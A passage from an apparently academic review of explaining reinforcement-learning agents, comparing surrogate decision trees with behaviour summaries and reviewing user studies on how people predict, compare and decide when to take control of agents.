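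A surrogate with a poor return may be an accurate copy of a poor agent. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared VIPER trees of at most 16 leaves with the networks they imitated on 17 tasks. In one task, an agent crosses a three-dimensional grid in which any cell may make it disappear. The network never learned the task, and both it and its tree scored 0. A network trained by another method scored 53. Vos and Verwer treat this as a weakness of VIPER, which needs a good network to imitate. But a surrogate meant as an explanation ought to fail where the agent fails, although two scores of 0 don't prove that both fail in the same way.

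Many of these papers report return because they want the tree to replace the network. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who extended VIPER to teams of agents in *MAVIPER*, say they measure performance because they intend to deploy the trees. Return is the right measure for that purpose, but it does not measure how well the trees describe the networks.

### How close recent surrogates come

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report both fidelity and return. They used three common algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, to train agents on each of three games: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently. They recorded 1,000 episodes and fitted three kinds of surrogate to every state the agent visited: a decision tree, a linear regression, and a logistic regression, which computes a probability for each action. Unlike VIPER, ReShap doesn't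 run the surrogate to collect more states. It also computes SHAP values to show which features influenced the agent, but doesn't use them to fit the surrogates.

The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
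| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

Linear regression does badly because it treats an action's number as a quantity, so it rounds a result of 6.76 to action 7. But the numbers are only labels, so a state that falls between a case for action 2 and a case for action 8 doesn't call for action 5.

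The table omits A2C on the two Atari games because that agent took the same action throughout. In Ms. Pac-Man it chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its surrogate tree is a single leaf that always agrees with the agent, which Qian and colleagues rightly call uninformative. High fidelity can also be uninformative when an agent takes one action most of the time. If a car goes straight in 90 per cent of states, a tree that always predicts "straight" has a fidelity of 90 per cent but gives no information about when the car turns. Fidelity is therefore easier to interpret when it is reported with the score of a surrogate that always predicts the most common action.

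For the DQN agent on Lunar Lander, the surrogate with higher fidelity earned the lower return. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned less than half of the agent's return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0 per cent and earned almost twice the agent's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but the order should be reversed for explaining the agent, because a surrogate that lands far better than the agent is clearly behaving differently. Even 78 per cent agreement is modest. If errors were independent, the tree would have about an 8 per cent chance of matching the agent for ten steps in a row.

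Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found a similar spread of returns. They fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to recordings of networks on ten control tasks. On five tasks, including balancing a pole and swimming, the tree's return was within about 3 per cent of the network's. It was only 56 per cent of the network's on HalfCheetah and 46 per cent on Walker2d, where simulated jointed bodies learn to run or walk. In one version of Lunar Lander, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. They don't report fidelity, which is how often a tree chose the network's action.

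Dispoto and colleagues applied EXPLAIN to an agent that trades a financial asset. The agent sees prices, times and the volumes on offer, and bets on whether the price will rise or fall. The linear surrogate buys if the volume that others want to buy at the best price exceeds the volume for sale, and sells if it is smaller. A trader can check this rule, and it made a profit in simulations without transaction costs. But the rule uses only two inputs, while importance scores computed from the agent itself gave considerable weight to most of the agent's inputs. The rule may therefore capture the profitable part of the agent's behaviour and leave out the rest.

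### Trees too large to follow

A decision tree is useful to a reader only if it is small. Vos and Verwer use the term *simulatability* for whether a person can work out a model's output by hand in reasonable time. There is no agreed size limit. Vos and Verwer chose a depth of three in their 2023 experiments, while Milani and colleagues allowed a depth of six, or up to 64 leaves, in *MAVIPER*.

Trees that match a good network are often large. VIPER's perfect Pong tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, though a tree with 127 nodes averages 20 points out of 21. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to reach 96 per cent of the network's return.

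These trees are of some use to a reader. The perfect Pong tree is at most 16 levels deep, so a patient person can work out any one action in no more than 16 comparisons. But nobody can read through all 385 leaves and come away with an idea of how the agent plays.

To prune a tree, Ringer and Tokic count how often the policy passes through each node, remove the least visited nodes, and run the smaller tree again. They undo a removal if the return drops too far, because some rarely visited nodes are essential. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the tree kept 89.8 per cent of the network's return with 1,024 leaves, 51.9 per cent with 121, and 78.4 per cent with 32. The return varied so much between episodes that the dip at 121 leaves may be partly due to chance.

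This kind of pruning preserves the tree's return but not necessarily its resemblance to the agent, because the algorithm accepts a removal that changes the tree's actions as long as the score doesn't fall. On the three-dimensional grid in Vos and Verwer's 2023 results, a tool that copies a policy exactly produced a tree with 68 decision nodes, while a tree with seven earned the same return. The smaller tree crosses the grid well but doesn't fully describe how the original policy does so.

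Readers also need to check that the reported scores were calculated from the printed tree. Qian and colleagues cut their printed trees to a depth of three to make them legible, but calculated fidelity and return from the full trees.

### Features without names

A tree also needs features that mean something to the reader. Pixels are poor features because a rule such as "if pixel 3,041 is darker than 0.4" doesn't help the reader understand the policy. Vos and Verwer left image-based games out of their 2024 experiments for this reason. There are two ways around this problem, and both have drawbacks.

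The original Pong network sees the screen, but Bastani and colleagues gave their tree seven numbers extracted from it, which describe the position and movement of the ball and the player's own paddle. People can read rules based on these features, such as a rule about the ball's speed. The choice of features also limits what the tree can explain. If the network reacts to the opponent's paddle, the tree can't show this, because none of the seven numbers describe that paddle.

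Al-Tamari and Kadour went further and designed a feature to suit the tree. An ordinary tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it needs many steps to express a rule that depends on both the angle of the pole and how fast it is falling. They combined the two into a single number, "pole urgency", equal to the angle plus a constant times the angular velocity. This kept the tree shallow and its rules understandable to an engineer. But the designers came up with urgency themselves, and the network may not combine the two quantities that way.

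ReShap uses features learned by a neural network, which compresses four successive Atari screens into 16 numbers. One branch of the surrogate for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man selects action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. When Qian and colleagues had a language model put this branch into ordinary English, it produced a sentence stating that feature 13 exceeded its threshold and the other two didn't. They acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. The tree describes how the 16 numbers lead to an action, but not how the network computes those numbers from the screens.

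Their Lunar Lander trees are much easier to read because the game supplies physical measurements. In one branch, the craft fires its main engine if it is falling faster than a certain speed and isn't rotating much to one side. Surrogates therefore work best as explanations when the agent's inputs already have names. A clip of Ms. Pac-Man needs no named features because the viewer can see the ghosts and the maze.

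## Does the viewer of a summary have to build the model instead?

A behaviour summary gives no rule for the states it leaves out, so viewers who want to predict the agent's actions in those states have to supply their own. This suggests that viewers still need a surrogate model and have to build it mentally.

### Why examples don't settle the policy

Suppose an agent has S states and A possible actions in each, and a summary shows what it does in n distinct states. In every other state the agent could take any of the A actions, so the number of deterministic policies that fit the summary is

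A^(S − n).

In one experiment described below, an agent moves around a grid of 81 tiles, with five possible actions on each. The summary covers at most 24 tiles, so at least 5⁵⁷ (about 7 × 10³⁹) policies fit it.

Exactly a fifth of these policies go left on any tile outside the summary, a fifth go right, and so on. The examples alone therefore give no reason to expect one action more than another. A viewer who predicts better than chance must be assuming something about the agent, such as that it behaves similarly in similar states or that it pursues a goal.

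Programs that fit decision trees face the same problem and solve it by assuming that a limited number of thresholds can describe the policy. But they usually fit the tree to thousands of states, and anyone can read the result.

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, define a viewer's knowledge of an agent as the share of states in which the viewer's idea of the policy is correct:

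K = (1/S) Σ 𝟙[π_R(s) = π_U(s)]

Here π_R is the agent's policy, π_U is the viewer's estimate of it, and 𝟙 equals 1 where the two agree and 0 elsewhere. The formula measures the fidelity of the viewer's mental model, but it weights every state equally, however often the agent visits it.

### Choosing examples for an assumed learner

If viewers generalise in a predictable way, a program can choose the examples that will lead them to the right policy. This is a form of *machine teaching*, which means finding the training examples from which a given learner best acquires something the teacher already knows. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied it to self-driving cars, a year before Huang's work on critical states. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the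 problem as

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) subject to |T| = k.

T is the summary, a set of k states with the agent's action in each. M is the assumed learner, π̂(T, M) is the policy it reconstructs from the summary, π* is the agent's real policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by how much the agent could lose there, whereas machine teaching scores a state by how much including it improves the learner's reconstruction.

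Lage and colleagues compared two learners. One uses imitation learning, so it predicts that the agent will do what it did in similar states. The program links every pair of states, with a stronger link the more alike they are, and spreads the known actions along the links. Suppose a new driving state has a similarity of 0.9 to an example where the car left the highway and 0.3 to one where it stayed. If leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, the new state scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. This is above 0.5, so the learner predicts that the car will leave. (The full calculation also links the new state to others outside the summary and solves for all of them together.)

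To choose examples for this learner, the program tries adding each remaining state to the summary, along with the agent's action there. It counts the mistakes the learner then makes in all the other states and keeps the addition that leads to the fewest. It repeats this until the summary is full.

The other learner uses inverse reinforcement learning. It infers the reward the agent pursues and then works out which actions would earn the most. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, so it only has to find the weights w. If the agent took action a in state s, then for every alternative action a′ the weights must satisfy

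w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) is the total amount of each feature the agent can expect to meet after taking action a in state s and then following its policy, with later amounts counting for less. The condition requires the agent's chosen action to be worth at least as much as any other.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that loses 1 point per step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. The viewer doesn't know the penalty for mud. On one map the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch, so the penalty is at least that of two steps. On another, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps and the robot drives through it, so the penalty is at most that of four steps. The viewer can now predict the robot's route on many maps that look nothing like these two, which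 an imitation learner can't do because it relies on resemblance to the maps it has seen.

Lage and colleagues adapted an algorithm called SCOT to choose examples for this second learner. SCOT lists the limits that the whole policy puts on the weights, then looks for the fewest trajectories that imply all of them. If the summary has room for more trajectories, it adds them at random.

Assuming that the agent has a goal leaves a viewer far fewer possibilities to consider. The tiles in the 81-tile grid have five colours, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points. A viewer who knew these values, but not which colour had which, would have only 120 reward functions to consider, compared with about 4 × 10⁵⁶ policies. However, the viewer also has to know that colour determines the reward, and the agent has to plan well. Huang and Lee both assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward. A trained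 neural network may act badly in ways that no simple reward explains, and a viewer who infers a sensible goal from its clips will predict sensible actions that it doesn't take.

Machine teaching, like some other selection methods, relies on a model that the viewer never sees. In machine teaching, this model is the assumed learner's reconstruction of the policy, which gives an action for every state, as a surrogate does.

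### How people depart from the ideal learner

An exact inverse reinforcement learner discards every reward function for which the observed trajectory is not the best one. In Huang's highway simulator, such a learner needed only one example to identify the right function. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could do this, since a person may not be able to tell a perfect trajectory from a nearly perfect one. They designed five approximate learners and chose a set of examples for each. In a study, 161 people watched examples of the car's driving and then tried to pick out its trajectory from four options in each of six new situations.

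The most successful examples were chosen for an approximate learner that keeps a reward function if its ideal trajectory runs physically close to the observed one. People who saw these examples did significantly better than people who saw the single example chosen for the exact learner, but not significantly better than people who saw eight random examples. Examples chosen for most of the other approximate learners brought little improvement. Huang and colleagues picked out the best of the five learners after seeing the results, so the finding needs repeating.

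Showing more examples didn't help in itself (the correlation with performance was 0.03). It mattered more whether the examples covered both of the car's strategies in each type of situation, such as merging in front of another car and merging behind it. People who had seen only one of the two did worse on tests of the other than people who had seen neither. A clip of the car merging behind fits both "always merges behind" and "merges behind when the gap is small", and viewers seem to have favoured the simpler rule. After Huang and colleagues added examples to cover the missing strategies, their selection did beat the random one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

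### What happens when the assumed learner is wrong

Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a program chooses examples for one kind of learner but a different kind reads them. Their three simulated tasks were the 81-tile gridworld, a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and one food pellet, and an HIV treatment simulator in which the agent sees six measurements from a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs. The summaries contained 24 states for the gridworld and HIV tasks and 12 for Pac-Man.

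Each learner generally reconstructed the policy best from the examples chosen for it, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring learner did about as well with the other learner's examples. In HIV, the imitation learner predicted few actions correctly from one mismatched summary, yet the policy it reconstructed earned nearly the same return as the agent, so return was as poor a guide to fidelity here as it is with decision trees. With matching summaries, imitation predicted more actions correctly in HIV and Pac-Man, while inferring the reward worked better in the gridworld.

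They then recruited 147 people for the gridworld and HIV tasks. Each person saw one summary, with 24 states for the gridworld or 12 for HIV, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The summary stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember it. The table shows the share of correct predictions in these nine states for the computer learners and for people.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Imitation learner | Reward-inferring learner | People | Chance |
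|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV | inferring the reward | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld | imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | inferring the reward | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the examples chosen for imitation. This fits what they said when they were asked afterwards how they had made their predictions. 78 per cent described matching the new patient's bar chart to similar ones in the summary, and only one person described working out what the treatments were for.

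The layout of the summaries may also have contributed. The imitation summary showed 12 separate states, while the other showed four runs of three consecutive states. Consecutive blood tests from one patient probably resemble each other, so someone who copies would have fewer distinct cases to copy from. The nine test states also exaggerate the effect of a mismatch. With the mismatched HIV examples, the imitation learner scored 0.33 on the test states, compared with 0.76 on all the states outside the summary. Lage and colleagues had selected the test states partly to preserve the advantage of matching.

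In the gridworld, how well people predicted the agent differed significantly with how they reasoned, but not with which summary they saw. The 20 people (27 per cent) who described inferring a goal averaged 0.66, while the 11 (15 per cent) who described copying averaged 0.27, not far above chance. One successful viewer wrote that the agent "chooses the shortest path to the nearest blue square". The other 58 per cent gave answers too vague to classify. The two groups were small, and people weren't assigned to a way of thinking, so those who paid more attention may have been more likely both to notice the goal and to predict well.

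More recent evidence also favours inferring a goal. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 25 people explained their answers while learning how two simulated robots behave. Fifteen reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those fifteen also predicted better than most of the others. However, the lessons came from earlier work that assumed people would reason about rewards, so the lessons may have encouraged them to do so.

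People probably infer goals when they can work out where an action leads. Anyone can see that stepping left brings the agent closer to a blue tile, but few people know how a drug will change six unlabelled bars. Lage and colleagues expected this difference when they chose the two tasks. Given equally well-chosen examples, the same person may therefore build a good model of a delivery robot but a poor model of a treatment agent.

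### Keeping track of what the viewer believes

A teacher that knows what a viewer already believes can choose examples to correct it. Qian and Unhelkar treat the viewer as holding several candidate policies, each with a probability. After an example of action a in state s, the probability b(e) of candidate e changes according to Bayes' rule:

b′(e) ∝ π_e(a | s) · b(e)

A candidate policy loses probability if it would have made the example shown unlikely. In the paper's rescue scenario, a robot puts out fires first, then clears debris, then picks up patients. One viewer might think it does the nearest task first, while another might expect it to start with the patient because it drives an ambulance. If the robot drives to a fire that is also the nearest task, this counts against "patient first" but not "nearest first". Only an example in which debris or a patient is closer than the fire would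 correct the "nearest first" belief. The calculation also can't raise the probability of a policy that isn't among the candidates, so the teacher has to guess in advance what viewers might think.

Qian and Unhelkar showed viewers selected examples and also let them ask what the robot would do in a state of their choice. Viewers learned more from this combination than from the selected examples alone.

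In a 2022 study, Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations that would surprise the viewer. Their program samples reward functions the viewer might currently believe in, works out the route each would lead the viewer to expect, and shows the demonstration that rules out the most reward functions. The 216 participants saw five to seven demonstrations for each of three tasks, then predicted complete routes on new maps. They found the best route on 86 per cent of easy maps, 71 per cent of medium ones and 40 per cent of hard ones.

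People scored higher on hard maps with the surprising demonstrations than with those chosen by an earlier method (44 against 37 per cent), but lower on easy maps (83 against 90 per cent). The overall difference was not significant. In theory, both selections narrowed down the possible rewards equally, so an ideal learner would have gained the same from either. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few surprising demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected for them to follow.

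In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the same researchers stopped relying on a forecast of what viewers would learn. Their program tests viewers after each short lesson and updates its estimate of their beliefs. When a viewer makes a mistake, it explains the right answer and offers another demonstration and more tests. In a study of 204 people, the researchers compared this method with a fixed set of demonstrations and measured how much less reward each predicted route earned than the agent's own route. The average loss was 0.24 with testing and 0.42 without it, a reduction of 43 per cent, although the median number of demonstrations and tests was the same. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks.

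Viewers' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The people whose mental models were less accurate apparently didn't notice.

### Do viewers need a complete model?

One reply is that many viewers never need to reconstruct the policy. A viewer has to get 81 actions right to predict the gridworld agent completely, but a buyer comparing two agents only has to choose between them. Amir and colleagues report that HIGHLIGHTS clips helped people make such comparisons.

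Even to reach a verdict, the viewer has to generalise. Someone who buys a car after seeing it merge safely five times assumes that it will merge safely elsewhere. This assumption is much cruder than a policy, because the buyer doesn't need to know whether the car will merge in front of another car or behind it, only that it will do so safely. The reply therefore works for choosing between agents, but not for a passenger who has to know what the car is about to do.

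Another reply is that viewers can build better models than a small tree because they already know a lot about the world. "Take the shortest path to the nearest blue square" is a short rule that gives an action on nearly every tile. A tree whose only features are the colours of the current tile and its neighbours can't express this rule, because the nearest blue tile may be further away. A tree that also had the direction of the nearest blue tile as a feature could express it in one short branch, but somebody would have to think of that feature first, as with Al-Tamari and Kadour's "pole urgency". Viewers thought of it themselves after seeing at most 24 tiles.

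Viewers' prior knowledge can also mislead them. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it went by colour alone. The experiments can't settle whether such knowledge helps more than it harms, because they were designed to exclude most of it. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood tests, and Lee and colleagues replaced mud and skateboards with coloured shapes. An experienced driver watching a car in real traffic might do much better than these participants, or might mistakenly expect the car to drive as a person would.

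### Checking a model in someone's head

Under either reply, it is still hard to check whether a viewer's model is right. A program can calculate the fidelity of a surrogate tree. Qian and Unhelkar's K has the same form, but they call it a latent quantity because nobody can directly observe π_U, the viewer's model of the policy. Researchers can estimate K only by asking the viewer what the agent would do.

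A short quiz gives only a rough estimate of a viewer's accuracy. If someone gets six out of nine questions right and the questions are a random sample of states, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent. A longer quiz would be more precise, but people also learn from being tested, especially if they hear the right answers, which is why Lee and colleagues use tests to teach. The result also applies to only one viewer, whereas all readers of a tree see the same tree, even if some misread it.

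Correct answers don't show which rule the viewer used either. A viewer who thinks the rescue robot does the nearest task first will correctly answer every question in which the fire is nearest. An examiner could ask viewers for the rule directly, but most of the explanations people gave in Lage's gridworld were too vague to classify. In Narayan's study, two people sorted the same set of explanations by type of reasoning and agreed on only 78 per cent of them.

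Testing a computer learner instead of a human viewer avoids all this, but the learner's score may reveal little about how well people would do. The reward-inferring learner predicted all nine test actions correctly from gridworld examples chosen for it, while people given the same examples averaged 37 per cent.

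## What do people learn from summaries and from surrogate models?

Researchers usually test behaviour summaries by asking people which of two agents is better, and they usually test surrogates by showing people the model and asking which action it gives. Both methods have done well in these experiments, but a person can succeed at one task and fail at the other.

### Picking the better Pac-Man player

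Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on three Ms. Pac-Man agents. After 200, 400 and 2,000 training games, the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a 10-cent bonus for picking the stronger one. The clips didn't show the score, so people had to judge the play itself.

The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries. One showed the first five clips of the agent's play, which is roughly what people see if they watch until they run out of time, and the other showed five random clips, which mostly contain common situations. Every participant judged all three pairs of agents with all three kinds of summary. A second experiment, with 48 participants, dropped the summary of first clips and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that keeps the clips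 varied.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio divides the odds with one summary by the odds with another. The last column of the table shows what each ratio would mean for someone who is right half the time with the simpler summary.

| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | 50% correct would become |
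|---|---|---|---|
| First | HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 12.09 | 92% |
| First | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2.38 | 70% |
| Second | HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 3.06 | 75% |
| Second | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 | 84% |

The opening clips were a weak baseline. They misled people most about the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to compare, apparently because the strongest agent takes more risks early in the game.

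Random clips are the more demanding baseline. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents are hard to tell apart with any summary, while the weakest and strongest differ so much that random clips are enough. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random clips on all three pairs, and this held when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both experiments.

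HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only when people chose between the two weaker agents (odds ratio 4.2). People often explained this choice by citing a clip in which a ghost caught the 200-game agent, or one in which the 400-game agent ate ghosts. The experiments had many viewers but very few summaries, and everyone apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of each agent. A few events may therefore have decided the result, and another run of the algorithm might have selected different clips.

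### When both agents are competent

Amitai and Amir expected HIGHLIGHTS to be less useful for comparing agents that all play reasonably well. They trained three agents on Frogger. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at perceiving cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. Seventy-four people compared the agents using either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS, which shows moments when two agents choose different actions.

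People who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent, even though the expert scores about twice as much as either of the others. Several thought the expert looked indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect that a single clip of the frog leaping between logs gave this impression. In an earlier experiment of theirs, HIGHLIGHTS had helped people compare Frogger agents whose skills differed more.

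People who saw DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on all three pairs. However, DISAGREEMENTS differs from HIGHLIGHTS both in which moments it chooses and in showing both agents on the screen at once, starting from the same position. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

A later experiment by Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), *Assessing Policy Updates*, does separate them. It showed three groups an old and a new policy side by side and varied only the situation in which the policies were shown. The agent moves around a grid, collecting coloured balls worth different numbers of points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then offered a new policy, choosing the one from a small ready-made set that agreed best with the corrections so far. The instructions warned participants that the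 new policy could be worse than the old one.

Participants in three groups then decided whether to keep the update. One group saw the two policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over 18 boards. The group shown the board with the largest difference did significantly better than every other group, including the one shown a random board. So how well people compare two policies side by side depends on which situation they are shown.

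The difference was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. People who saw the most revealing board chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.0 per cent for people who saw the board they had corrected, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Seeing the agent improve where they had corrected it seems to have persuaded many in the second group that it had improved everywhere. They were better at judging whether the update had helped on that particular board.

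The program could find the most revealing board because it knew how many points each ball was worth. A program comparing two cars would first need to know what the buyer values.

### Describing what an agent is trying to do

Huber and colleagues asked people to describe agents as well as rank them. The agents were three neural networks trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one earned the normal score but lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

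Each of the 133 participants saw one of four kinds of summary, with clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and shown with or without saliency maps laid over them. Participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to the agent. Two of the researchers had written down the correct answers before the study began.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips picked the right objects significantly more often than people who saw random clips, and were more satisfied with the explanation. When no saliency maps were shown, they also chose the better agent more often. These findings extend the earlier Pac-Man result to agents that use neural networks, and suggest that people can learn something about an agent's goals, as well as its skill, from well-chosen clips.

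The saliency maps made no significant difference. Written descriptions were best when people saw both HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and maps, but this was only a trend. Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers, and one called the green highlighting neither useful nor relevant. Huber and colleagues think people find it hard to follow the highlighted areas in a moving video and then work out how those areas affect the agent's long-term plans.

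The clips seemed to help people recognise goals, such as eating power pills, while the maps seemed to help them notice what the agent was attending to, such as Pac-Man's own position. People who saw no maps didn't identify that position as a central source of information. A surrogate tree also shows which inputs lead to an action, so the weak results for saliency maps suggest that people may not make much use of such information. But a tree may not fail in the same way, since it is a fixed set of rules that people can read at their own pace.

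Amitai and Amir also tested descriptions, with 45 participants and simulated cars on a highway. They had rewarded one car for speed and keeping to the rightmost lane, another for staying away from all nearby vehicles, and a third for speed and keeping its distance from the vehicle in front. Participants had to say which of two cars showed more of a given trait.

DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS on one of two pairs of cars, but mostly because of a coincidence in the HIGHLIGHTS clips. All the clips of the car that avoided other vehicles showed it in the rightmost lane, so it presumably looked like the car that preferred that lane. DISAGREEMENTS misled people on one question about the other pair. The third car had an empty lane ahead in some clips, so it drove fast and seemed less concerned about distance than it was. The difference on that question was not significant,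 but both cases show how viewers can mistake a coincidence among five clips for a preference.

### Deciding when to take control

In their 2018 work on critical states, Huang and colleagues tested whether examples of a policy's behaviour help people judge when to take control from it, first in Pong and then in simulated driving.

The Pong experiment used sets of critical states put together by hand, each with at most one flaw. In one set, the policy took the wrong action in a critical state. In another, a critical state was missing, as it would be if the policy didn't treat that state as critical. The 72 participants were split into six groups, one of which saw no examples and was told only that the policy won in 95 per cent of cases. Participants rated their trust in the policy and said whether they would take control in each of six situations.

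A visible mistake sharply lowered all the ratings, but a missing critical state didn't. People who saw the set with the missing state were somewhat more inclined to take control, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11, in a test that also covered sets with an unnecessary critical state). Even with the flawless set, almost half of people took control in a critical situation although they had seen the policy handle a similar one correctly.

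In the driving study, 60 people each saw two policies, one of which had trained for longer. The policies crashed at similar rates, once in 700 time steps and once in 640, but the weaker one failed in a few simple traffic situations. One group saw each policy's critical states, another saw random states, and a third watched a minute of continuous driving. Participants who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one, but the other two groups were not. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

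People who saw critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues see this as a benefit because it means people trusted the policies more. It is less clear that the weaker policy deserved that trust, since it failed in at least two of the seven critical situations in the test. The main analysis combined the answers for all seven, so it shows that people treated the weaker policy with more caution overall, but not that they took control in the situations where it fails.

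### Confidence and missing information

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had judged an agent. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, participants comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Of the two remaining pairs, they were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS on one and with random clips on the other. (The paper calls both pairs "low-difficulty", so one label must be wrong.) In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again led to better choices than random clips without raising confidence. On the easiest pair, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made people more confident than HIGHLIGHTS did, but not significantly more accurate.

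Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the Pong results, where people reacted strongly to a visible mistake but hardly at all when a critical state was missing from the summary. However, each group had only about a dozen people, and Pong is simple enough that viewers may have assumed the policy could handle the missing case.

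Satisfaction was not a reliable guide either. In the study of policy updates, the three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied. People who saw the board they had corrected gave their demonstrations the highest ratings for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but they accepted many more harmful updates than people who saw the most revealing board. In the Frogger experiment, there was also no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction, despite the large difference in correct choices. The better clips clearly led to higher satisfaction only in the Pac-Man study with saliency maps.

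Solomon and colleagues also measured trust by letting participants choose, at the end of the experiment, whether to play for a bonus themselves or let the agent they had trained play. Among people who had seen the most revealing boards, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. None of the other groups showed this difference. Because participants act on their trust with money at stake, this choice can show whether they trust the right agents, which a rating alone can't.

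### Working through a surrogate by hand

In studies of readable models, participants use the models. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three models that balance a pole on a cart. The models were a decision tree, a decision list (a chain of rules in which each condition leads either to an action or to the next rule) and a neural network that the researchers had simplified so that people could do the arithmetic. Participants worked out each model's action in five states.

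People finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret and use. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it. Silva and colleagues tested their hypotheses using time and ratings, and did not analyse how many actions people got right.

Silva and colleagues trained the tree and the list in this study to balance the pole directly, so neither was a surrogate. They also built a surrogate by fitting an ordinary tree to the recorded actions of their best agent. It averaged 66 points, compared with 499.5 for the tree in the user study and 500 for the best agents. None of the 15 participants read the surrogate. The user study shows that people can follow a small tree more easily than a small network, but nobody proposes having people multiply out a network's weights as a way to explain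 an agent.

Qian and colleagues tested a real surrogate in the human study for ReShap. They gave 50 people the decision tree fitted to their PPO agent for Ms. Pac-Man, together with four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and the time people took on each question, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that ReShap preserves human comprehensibility and trust. But the participants read only one tree, for one game, so the study can't show whether they would have found another explanation clearer or quicker to use.

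The questions may also belong to a different version of the tree from the one printed, which makes it hard to know what the answers measure. For the questions, the paper lists values for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000. The printed tree starts by comparing feature 13 with 0.81, and no feature has a value above 13 in the paper's worked examples.

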